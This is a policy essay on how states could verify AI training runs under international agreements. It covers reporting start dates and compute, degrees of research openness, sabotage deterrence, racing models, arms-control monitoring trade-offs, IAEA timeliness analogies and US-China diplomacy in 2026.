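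Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend protecting methods mainly through compartments. Their two highest levels of protection include isolated buildings and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A multinational project would have to impose these restrictions on staff from several countries. A reporting office could stay outside the compartments, because its officials need the chip calendar, not the code. More governments could then read the declarations without more people gaining access to the methods.

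### Four degrees of openness

The most detailed debate about openness covers far more than dates and compute. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group that Kokotajlo leads, published *AI 2040*, a plan under which the United States and China would jointly regulate AI. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan would delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, making companies more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. *AI 2040* sets out four options for how much outsiders should see.

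| Option | What may leave the research sites | Share of algorithmic progress likely to leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, methods and documents, which anyone may read | about 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Redacted reports, finished models and the researchers themselves | about 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Finished models only, with researchers and auditors confined to the site | about 14% |
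| A ban on compute-intensive AI research | Nothing, since there are no new methods to protect | No estimate |

Even the most open option would protect a model's parameters by capping outgoing data at about one megabyte a second. At that rate, copying a model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, out of the site would take 23 days even if nobody else used the connection.

The percentages are guesses, which the group itself calls very rough. Its members are not security experts, and they invite experts to make better forecasts. On these estimates, filtering seems to give only limited protection, because researchers who go home in the evening take what they know with them. To reduce the leak to 14 per cent, the project would have to confine its staff, which would prevent outsiders from judging whether the work was safe.

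The group prefers total transparency because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. When only companies and a few officials see the evidence, the people best able to judge a risk work for the firms that profit from taking it. Publication would let academics and competitors find mistakes. It would also weaken the incentive to race for better methods, since any discovery would soon be public. A cheat would have to fool anyone who might analyse the logs, instead of a small team of auditors.

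The drawback is that secret projects would get the published methods too. The group hopes to limit the damage by steering progress towards using more compute than a hidden project would have. In its scenario, such a project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, when the world has about 200 million. However, *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the team had different intuitions about hidden projects and remain substantially uncertain.

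Critics disagreed about whether governments would or should accept this much openness. An evaluator at METR, an organisation that assesses dangerous abilities in AI models, welcomed the idea in Planned Obsolescence. For a recent risk report, METR had to justify each question to the companies in advance, and for months only a few of its staff could discuss all the answers. But the evaluator called total transparency "a very tall order", because companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China.

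In the online discussion of the plan, one reader argued that governments should restrict the spread of AI methods, as Washington restricted radar research, because someone might publish a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware. Another replied that if only the American and Chinese governments had such a method, each could use it without the other knowing. A critical essay with the same main title, *AI 2040*, approved of telling the public how companies train AI but objected that the plan gives no procedure for settling disputes. In the plan's scenario, the two presidents simply bargain and threaten.

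A rule on start dates and compute can avoid most of this argument. Under all three options that allow new runs, the American and Chinese governments would see how the chips are used, so they would know when a run started and how large it was. The leak estimates differ because the options treat algorithms differently. A state could reasonably reject all four options and still declare its runs.

### Sabotage

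Some strategists want states to be able to attack one another's AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that no great power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states would therefore disable the project first. Knowing this, no state would try to gain sole control. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

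The possible responses range from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM is already the default, because large data centres are hard to defend. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

The threat works only if rivals can find the project, distinguish it from a data centre that serves ordinary customers, and judge its progress in time to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to begin with espionage and then use the threat of attack to demand inspections. They also regard compute as the most reliable sign of what a model can do. Among the models they plot, which used roughly 10²² to 10²⁵ FLOP, compute and overall ability have a correlation of 96.5 per cent.

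The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objects, with good reason, that rivals would find progress towards superintelligence hard to observe. A correlation across a thousandfold range of compute is little help in comparing two frontier projects that differ by a factor of two. Grok 4 used at least fifty times as much compute as any model in that range, yet it was not markedly better than smaller competitors. Outsiders also appear to have missed both of OpenAI's pauses until the company disclosed them. A state deciding on sabotage with evidence this poor could easily spare a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

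*AI 2040* includes a similar objection, raised in reply to one of the plan's writers. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show both sides that missiles are in the air. With AI, the warning would come from experts who disagree about what they are seeing. A government might then suspect that its rival would use the threat for some other purpose, such as damaging its economy.

MAIM also gives a state a reason to hide when a run starts, because a rival that learns of the run later has less time to prepare an attack. Knowing the start date would help a rival most with covert tampering, which has to happen during training. It would help less with a physical strike, since the buildings are visible all year. Engineers also save copies of the parameters, so destroying a site late in a run would not necessarily destroy the work.

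Keeping a training run secret is also dangerous, because a rival that cannot tell a threatening run from routine work may attack earlier or hit more sites than it needs to. Hendrycks and colleagues want greater transparency partly to protect data centres that only serve customers. A government can therefore benefit from declaring a run that stays within agreed limits. But it will want to hide a run that would provoke an attack, whatever the rule says, so a declaration that rivals cannot check does little to reassure them.

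Sharing a project might make sabotage less attractive. Attacking a data centre owned by six governments, with engineers from several of them inside, would antagonise all six. But a shared project also gives spies more governments and contractors to recruit from, and spying is the first step towards sabotage.

### Racing

Even without theft or sabotage, rivals might respond to a declaration by hurrying. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this danger. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

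**score = capability − safety**

and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. The number e measures enmity: at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means that skill matters much more than taking risks.

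Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best, given what the others do. The model's formulas then give the chance of disaster, which for two teams is as follows:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

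A reporting rule would move rivals towards the last column of the table, where capabilities are public. At full enmity and µ = 3, this doubles the danger. When capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a leader that knows it is only 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has an 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Without knowing how close its rival was, it would take the same risk only if its own capability were low. Public information is safer than private information only in the bottom row, where enmity is low and skill matters little.

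The result depends on strong assumptions. The team with the highest score always wins, each team chooses its safety level once, and nobody negotiates, inspects or punishes. The information in the model is about capability, whereas a start date shows only that a rival has begun. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can prevent the trust that agreements need. They also find that fewer teams usually make a race safer, which favours shared projects. At e = 1 and µ = 2, with all capabilities public, cutting the number of teams from five to two lowers the risk from 67 to 42 per cent.

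A later model, in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), allows for luck, so the better-performing state is more likely to win but not certain to. A number m, called decisiveness, sets how much a small lead matters. Public information leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to cut safety if they discover they are close. When m is high, the second effect is stronger and public information is more dangerous than private information, as in the earlier model. When m is lower, public information is safer. In the paper's main illustration, the change comes at m = 6, where a state level with its rival could raise its chance of winning from 50 to about 65 per cent by cutting its safety level by 0.1.

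Disclosure can slow a race or speed it up, and history offers examples of both. In the late 1950s the United States believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and built its own as fast as it could. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have slowed that race. But the public launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed that the space race was close, and it pushed President Eisenhower to speed up an American satellite programme he had been content to let lag. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their theory, so the cases show that both effects can happen but not which is more common.

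The size of the gap also matters in related models. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that if two states are at most moderately hostile, or the trailing state is fairly weak, the trailing state will deploy a risky technology only after catching up with the leader. In *The IAEA Solution*, the leader shares other discoveries in exchange for the laggard's promise not to pursue one kind of technology, and whether this deal prevents a race depends on how far apart the two are.

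The compute total is the fact most likely to affect a race, because rivals can use it to judge roughly how they compare. A state planning a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP might skip safety tests to finish first if it learned that its rival was using 5 × 10²⁶. If the rival were using 5 × 10²⁷, the state might give up or look for a deal. Rivals might also rush to finish before a declared end date. The start date alone is less provocative, although a state might bring its own run forward if it had expected its rival to start later.

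We don't know how decisive a lead in AI development would be. If a lead of a few weeks could give one state lasting control, m is high and disclosure is dangerous, but if rivals can catch up, openness is more likely to calm them. Secrecy also helps less when rivals have good spies, which is partly why Kokotajlo stopped believing that openness would speed up the race.

### Monitoring that exposes too much

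Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, give a more general account of why states refuse disclosure. They argue that monitoring under an arms-control agreement must be good enough to catch cheating, but must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack, or to build up its own arms, than to keep the agreement. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the monitored state can safely allow, no deal is possible.

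Their condition for deterring a secret cheat, leaving out the discounting of future gains, is

**[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k**

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches it. S is the value of the deal that the cheat stands to lose, G is what the cheat would gain by succeeding, and k is the cost of trying. With S at 1, G at 5 and k at 0.1, monitoring has to catch the effort at least 33 per cent of the time if its chance of success in each period is 10 per cent, and at least 88 per cent of the time if that chance is 20 per cent. Larger clusters make agreements harder because they finish a forbidden run sooner, which raises the chance of success in each period.

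The model also assumes that everyone learns immediately when a state cheats successfully, since a newly armed state wants to use its strength in bargaining. An intelligence agency with a secret AI model might prefer to keep it hidden, so AI agreements would probably need better monitoring than the formula implies.

Coe and Vaynman find the same difficulty in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein. Inspectors who examined it thoroughly would have learned how to reach him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to sites tied to his security, and American officials took the obstruction as proof of guilt. A state that bars inspectors from a data centre may likewise be protecting something other than a hidden training run.

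Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They failed to limit armies and air forces, because those limits would have required inspections and Britain feared revealing what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". A weak state can have as much reason to hide its stocks as a strong one. Technology doesn't automatically remove this problem. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that information that helps to monitor an agreement can also give the other side a military advantage.

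Negotiators can sometimes reduce the danger of disclosure by agreeing to measure less. American officials first proposed inspecting missile sites anywhere and at any time, then realised they could not accept the same inspections at home. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles relied on narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. For AI, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could inspect the code on site and report only whether the project was obeying the rules.

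This trade-off is mildest for a training run's start date. The date reveals little beyond the timing of the work, but the computing logs that prove it may also contain code and job descriptions. A sealed sensor that recorded only the start time could avoid exposing them. It would have to work on clusters that also run other jobs, and no such sensor is ready.

Verifying a run's length requires the same kind of evidence over several months, so it reveals few new secrets. But it lets a rival predict when the model will be finished. The parties could agree to report only that training was continuing and confirm the end when it came, which would make it harder for rivals to race to beat that date. Rivals would then have less time to prepare for the finished model.

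The trade-off is most severe for compute. To check the total, inspectors have to know how many chips the run used and how heavily it used them. Counting chips on site may also show them the building's power supply, cooling and guards, which would help an attacker. If outsiders can estimate a country's total stock only to within millions of chips, a verified figure could reveal that the country is weaker than they expected. The parties could declare compute in bands, such as 3 to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and set the measuring equipment to report only the band. They could still enforce a threshold at the edge of a band, and rivals would learn less about how close the race was.

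If a government trains models in the same building where it breaks codes or plans military operations, every inspection threatens those secrets too. A company or a multinational project can more easily use a separate civilian site. Members of a multinational project are also less likely to attack one another, so they can accept closer monitoring from each other than they would from a rival. A national project could gain some of the benefit of a separate site by moving its declared runs away from its most secret work, but its rivals would then wonder what remained at the old site.

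## Judging whether an arms-control agreement could be verified

An arms-control agreement doesn't need inspectors who catch every violation. It needs the other parties to learn of a serious violation early enough to do something about it. Detection time is the interval between the start of a violation and the moment other parties know of it. They then need time to confirm the evidence, settle on a response and carry it out. An agreement therefore passes the test if

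**detection time + response time < time the violator needs to finish the model**

If a forbidden run takes 29 days and governments need two weeks to respond, they have to find out about it within 15 days. If a larger cluster finished the same run in half the time, they would have to find out on the first day.

### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

The IAEA plans its inspections around two measures. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. Conversion time is how long the state would need to turn that material into a bomb's metal components. In its 2001 safeguards glossary, the IAEA says detection time should roughly match conversion time. It also gives deadlines, called timeliness goals, for inspectors to notice that a significant quantity is missing.

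| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxide or another pure compound | The same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

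The conversion times assume that a cheating state already has the workshops, has practised on dummy components and has built every part of the bomb except the nuclear ones. Even so, the inspectors' deadline for plutonium metal is looser than these times imply, because a state could turn stolen metal into components in ten days, almost three weeks before that deadline. The agency accepts longer deadlines in states where it has concluded that there is no undeclared material or activity. It plans its sampling to give a 90 per cent chance of detection where it wants high assurance and a 20 per cent chance where low assurance is enough, and it usually keeps false alarms to 5 per cent or less.

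For AI, negotiators could define the significant quantity as an amount of compute, say 10²⁷ FLOP. The conversion time would be how long the violator's largest cluster needs to perform that many operations. At 40 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision, that is 290 days for 100,000 H100-equivalents, 29 days for a million and 20 days for all of Colossus 2.

The comparison fails when inspectors arrive late. They can still discover that uranium is missing from a store, but a chip used for a hidden run in January is back at its usual work in February, and an inspector who counts the chips will find them all there. AI inspectors therefore depend on records made during the violation.

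The nuclear figures also rest on physics and change slowly. The IAEA's 2022 glossary has the same conversion times as the 2001 edition. For AI, nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model requires, better methods keep reducing the amount, and the size of the largest cluster has lately doubled every seven months. An AI deadline could therefore be out of date within a year. Inspectors can demand the return of stolen plutonium, but a state that has finished a model can copy its parameters to a hidden server before handing anything over.

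The IAEA has never applied its full system to the states that matter most here. China, the United States and the other three recognised nuclear-weapon states have voluntary agreements, under which each chooses which civilian facilities to offer for inspection.

Treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reviews three types of nuclear agreement and concludes that, with certain preparations, AI agreements would be no harder to verify than agreements states have already verified. Researchers would have to develop secure, affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets. Governments would also have to set up an incomplete inspection system early, with enough legal authority to close its gaps quickly once they wanted to. However, that conclusion dates from 2023, when even the largest cluster would have needed more than nine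 months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and inspectors who could work with nine months' warning may not be able to work with three weeks'.

### A 29-day run on a million chips

Suppose a government starts a training run on 1 January on a million H100-equivalents. The run performs 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day and reaches 10²⁷ FLOP on 30 January. When others learn of it depends on the reporting rule and on whether the government obeys that rule.

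| Source of warning | When others learn, if the government obeys | Share of the run done | If the government hides the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board approval with 60 days' notice | 2 November | None | No warning |
| Notice within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ FLOP | 15 January at the latest | 49% | No warning |
| Monthly ledger of all chip time | 1 February at the earliest | All | 1 February at the earliest, if auditors spot the missing chip-hours |
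| Satellite images | The site a year or more ahead, the run never | – | The same |

Board approval gives by far the most warning, and it comes while the other members can still refuse. But a government that means to cheat will skip the vote, so someone has to notice that training has begun. In a shared project, partners may notice within days because chips they had reserved are busy. Outside governments don't get this warning from a national project, because they have no chips reserved in it.

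The two-week notice leaves 15 days to respond, one more than the assumed response takes. If the parties had set the threshold at 10²⁷ FLOP, the notice would be useless because it would be due on 13 February, two weeks after the run ended.

A monthly ledger can expose a dishonest government because the ledger must account for every chip, whether or not anyone has declared a run. However, it can arrive after a run has finished. A run that began on 20 January would be 41 per cent complete when the ledger appeared on 1 February, but a government that wanted to cheat would start on 1 January and finish before the month ended. A weekly ledger would reach the other parties on 8 January, with 24 per cent of the run done and three weeks left. The parties could copy the IAEA and tie the reporting interval to the size of the cluster, with monthly ledgers for 100,000 chips and weekly ones for a million.

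Satellite images would show a site of this size long before January, so rivals would know that such a run was possible but not that it had started.

### Four possible agreements

The least demanding agreement would require states to give notice of every large run without forbidding any. To check compliance, a verifier needs to know when the run started, since a state could hide this by giving notice late, and needs enough evidence about compute to tell whether the run was above the threshold for notice. The start date is easy to hide, but a state that cheats gains only surprise, so its rivals can tolerate weaker checks than they would under a ban. Rivals depend on one government for the start date of a national project, whereas all the members of a multinational project already know the date, and the project's treaty can require them to pass it on.

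A compute cap would let each state train models up to, say, 10²⁷ FLOP. Inspectors would need to know a run's total compute most of all, and would use its start date and length mainly to calculate that total. In many cases, a site's capacity alone would show that it could not have reached the cap. A 100,000-chip site would need 290 days to reach it, so inspectors could check the site every few months. At a million-chip site, they would have to track compute use continuously and make sure that two declared runs of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP were not really one. The main evidence for a national project's total would be its own accounts, but in a multinational project, partners who pay by the chip-hour would have reason to check the total themselves.

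*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a much cruder cap, on the gigawatts of new data centres that the United States and China may build. Outsiders could check compliance by satellite, without knowing any of the three facts. The cap would work equally well for national and multinational projects. But it would not limit existing sites, and Colossus 2 could already reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 20 days, so the cap would only stop that time from getting much shorter.

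To verify a pause on new training runs, a verifier needs to know only whether any run has begun since the pause took effect, unless the agreement exempts small runs, in which case length and compute also matter. Governments could verify a pause fairly easily if they shut the data centres down, since a site without power cannot train models. But they would rather keep serving users, which looks much like training from outside. A state could also claim that its run had begun before the pause, so the parties would need to register every unfinished run, and the saved parameters of each, on the first day. Engineers from partner states could see a run restart at a shared site, but a verifier would need instruments or resident inspectors at a national one.

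An agreement could instead limit the share of computing that goes to research, for example to 30 per cent. This limit is the hardest of the four to check, because the verifier needs to know the compute used by every run and experiment as well as the state's total computing capacity, including chips abroad. Its effect also depends on the averaging period. A 30 per cent limit averaged over a 90-day quarter would let the owner use all million chips for research for 27 days, almost long enough to complete the run in the timeline. If the limit applied to each day separately, only 300,000 chips would be available for research and the run would take 97 days.

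Labels are also hard to verify, because AI agents doing research generate text just as a model serving customers does. A national project might have no customers, so it could easily describe research as official use. Members of a multinational project already divide the chips among themselves and would have some reason to challenge each other's labels.

| Agreement | Start | Length | Compute | Main evidence for a national project | What a multinational project adds |
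|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of large runs | Essential | As declared | Above or below the threshold | The government's own notice | Members know the date and can pass it on |
| Compute cap | Useful | Useful | Essential | Continuous accounting on site | Partners check the total they pay for |
| Pause on new runs | Essential | Not needed | Only to exempt small runs | Closed sites, instruments or resident inspectors | Partners' engineers could see a restart |
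| Limit on research share | Not needed if the limit applies daily | Not needed | Essential, for all work | A full ledger with honest labels | Partners can challenge the labels |

The last column applies only to the project's own data centres, not to members' parallel runs at home. Ruling out runs elsewhere is difficult because a state can prove that it carried out a declared run by producing the records, but has no comparable way to prove that it carried out no others. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof.

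### What a clean inspection is worth

Since proof is out of reach, the practical question is how far a clean inspection should lower a rival's suspicion. Suppose the rival starts by thinking there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden run. This figure, like the others in this example, is an assumption chosen to show the arithmetic. In 1,000 such situations there would be 100 hidden runs. Checks that caught half of them would miss 50, so 950 inspections would find nothing and 50 of those would be wrong, or about 5 per cent. Checks that caught 90 per cent would miss 10 out of 910, or about 1 per cent. In general,

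**chance of a hidden run after finding nothing = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + 1 − p]**

where p is the rival's initial estimate and d is the chance that the checks catch a hidden run.

| Initial estimate | Checks catch 20% | Checks catch 50% | Checks catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 9% |

A rival that initially sees a 50 per cent chance of a violation still sees a 9 per cent chance after the best checks in the table, almost the same as the more trusting rival's starting estimate. The same inspection can therefore satisfy one government but not another.

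Governments also need to treat alarms with care, because some will be false. If 100 of the 1,000 cases involve hidden runs, and the checks catch 90 per cent of those but wrongly flag 5 per cent of honest states, there will be 90 correct alarms and 45 false ones. A government that retaliated at every alarm would be retaliating against an honest state a third of the time.

The sums also show how much a shared project could help. Suppose 60 of the 100 hidden runs take place at declared sites and 40 at undeclared ones, and searches find a fifth of the runs at undeclared sites. If checks at a national project's declared sites catch half of the hidden runs there, a clean result leaves a 6.4 per cent chance of a hidden run. If partners' records help checks in a shared project catch 90 per cent, the chance falls to 4.1 per cent. Even perfect checks at declared sites would leave a 3.4 per cent chance,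 because searches would still miss 32 runs at undeclared sites. Once a project reports well to its members, more checking at its declared sites therefore adds little reassurance.

Nobody has measured d for a real cluster whose owner was trying to cheat. In August 2026, IFP, a Washington think tank, proposed a contest that might produce a first estimate. Each team would run a cluster smaller than 1 MW under a mock agreement, and the organisers would pay prizes to teams that broke the agreement without being caught and to teams that proved another team had broken it. The results would replace an assumed value of d with an estimate for declared sites, but they would be of little use for judging undeclared sites.

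### Where diplomacy stands

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts the plan for AI safety talks among the most important results of their May summit in Beijing. In Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the next exchange in their dialogue on AI's risks and benefits was due by November.

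The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November and lasted about an hour (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military action by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Checking compliance could be harder than checking a training run, because Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in weapons.

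Nothing reported from the three meetings obliges either government to declare a training run. The two governments could use the incident channel for such notices. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

Researchers have gone further than their governments. On 24 November, Chinese and Western scholars published a joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), on how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. For instance, "no dangerous training" might become "these chips performed less than 10²⁶ FLOP in January". The scholars discuss three ways of checking such claims, which they regard as complementary: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. These presumably correspond to the methods described earlier: inspectors and audits, technical proofs about a computation,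 and instruments in chips and data centres.

Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust. They say the methods vary in maturity and need more research, testing and discussion with officials and industry. The paper gives negotiators on both sides a common vocabulary, though it doesn't commit either government to anything.

In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development. But some advocates think governments could act without new tools. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", an idea it credits to Dan Hendrycks. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to messages, work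 logs, code and records of computing. Companies already keep most of these records for their own use, and AI systems could help inspectors search them.

Inspectors with that much access would probably learn of a large run within days, soon enough to pass the test. They could also check compliance with a limit on research computing, because they would see what each job was for. But each side would also see the other's methods. AI Frontiers argues that states can easily steal these anyway, but that offers little reassurance to a government that still hopes to protect them. The plan also suits companies and shared civilian sites much better than a national project inside a military establishment.

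Inspectors would not see undeclared sites. To find them, the proposal relies on chipmakers' production and sales records, satellite images and electricity data. Estimates of China's total stock of chips vary by millions, which suggests the search would not be as straightforward as the proposal says it could be.

IFP is more cautious about what governments can verify today. It says the field has barely 50 people worldwide, by some optimistic measures, and warns that without better tools "pacing" could become a euphemism for a pause, because governments could verify only blunt limits. It therefore recommends a public-private consortium to develop verification tools and a pilot data centre built for verification.

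It also recommends that American intelligence agencies get better at finding large foreign computing sites and working out what they do, using intercepted signals, human sources, satellite and infrared images, and records of chip supplies. This work needs no treaty, and it would raise the chance of finding an undeclared site, which was the larger part of the remaining risk in the probability example. It could also support an agreement that the two countries signed in a hurry, before better instruments were ready.

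### The sceptics' case

Many sceptics doubt that better detection would bring an agreement much closer. Vice President JD Vance, quoted in AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, said he did not know whether the United States would pause if AI became intolerably risky, because China might not do the same. Good monitoring could reduce that worry about cheating, but even perfect monitoring would not resolve other objections.

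China has little reason to accept an agreement that keeps it permanently behind the United States, and *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that it will refuse one. The paper says Washington should use the threat of throttling to bring about a mutual deal. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the summit, the US government had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Trump also spoke in Shenzhen against global regulation of AI.

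Which side gains depends on the kind of agreement. Suppose one side has a million chips and the other has 300,000. Limiting research to 30 per cent of each side's chips leaves them with 300,000 and 90,000 research chips, so the ratio between them stays the same. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP favours the weaker side because it lets both train equally large models, though the stronger side would take 29 days and the weaker side 97. A pause freezes the gap between their models, which IFP puts at around eight months. Even if inspectors could verify all these limits perfectly, the two governments would still disagree about which to adopt. A duty to give notice avoids most of that disagreement because it restricts neither side's training.

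The sceptics are probably right that politics is the larger obstacle today, but politics and verification affect each other. IFP points out that nuclear powers have often refused to sign agreements they could not verify. Worse relations also make governments more distrustful, and the example with even odds showed that a distrustful government needs stronger evidence from the instruments.

An agreement can also collapse without any secret violation. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a contributor to the AI Futures Project's plan, rates the breakdown of a deal as a bigger and more underrated danger than covert projects. When a state withdraws openly, detection is immediate, but a state with a million chips could still finish the run 29 days later. A lower limit on the number of chips would lengthen that period, though better sensors would not. An agreed way to disable chips if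 the deal failed would also lengthen it, and the post proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" for this purpose.
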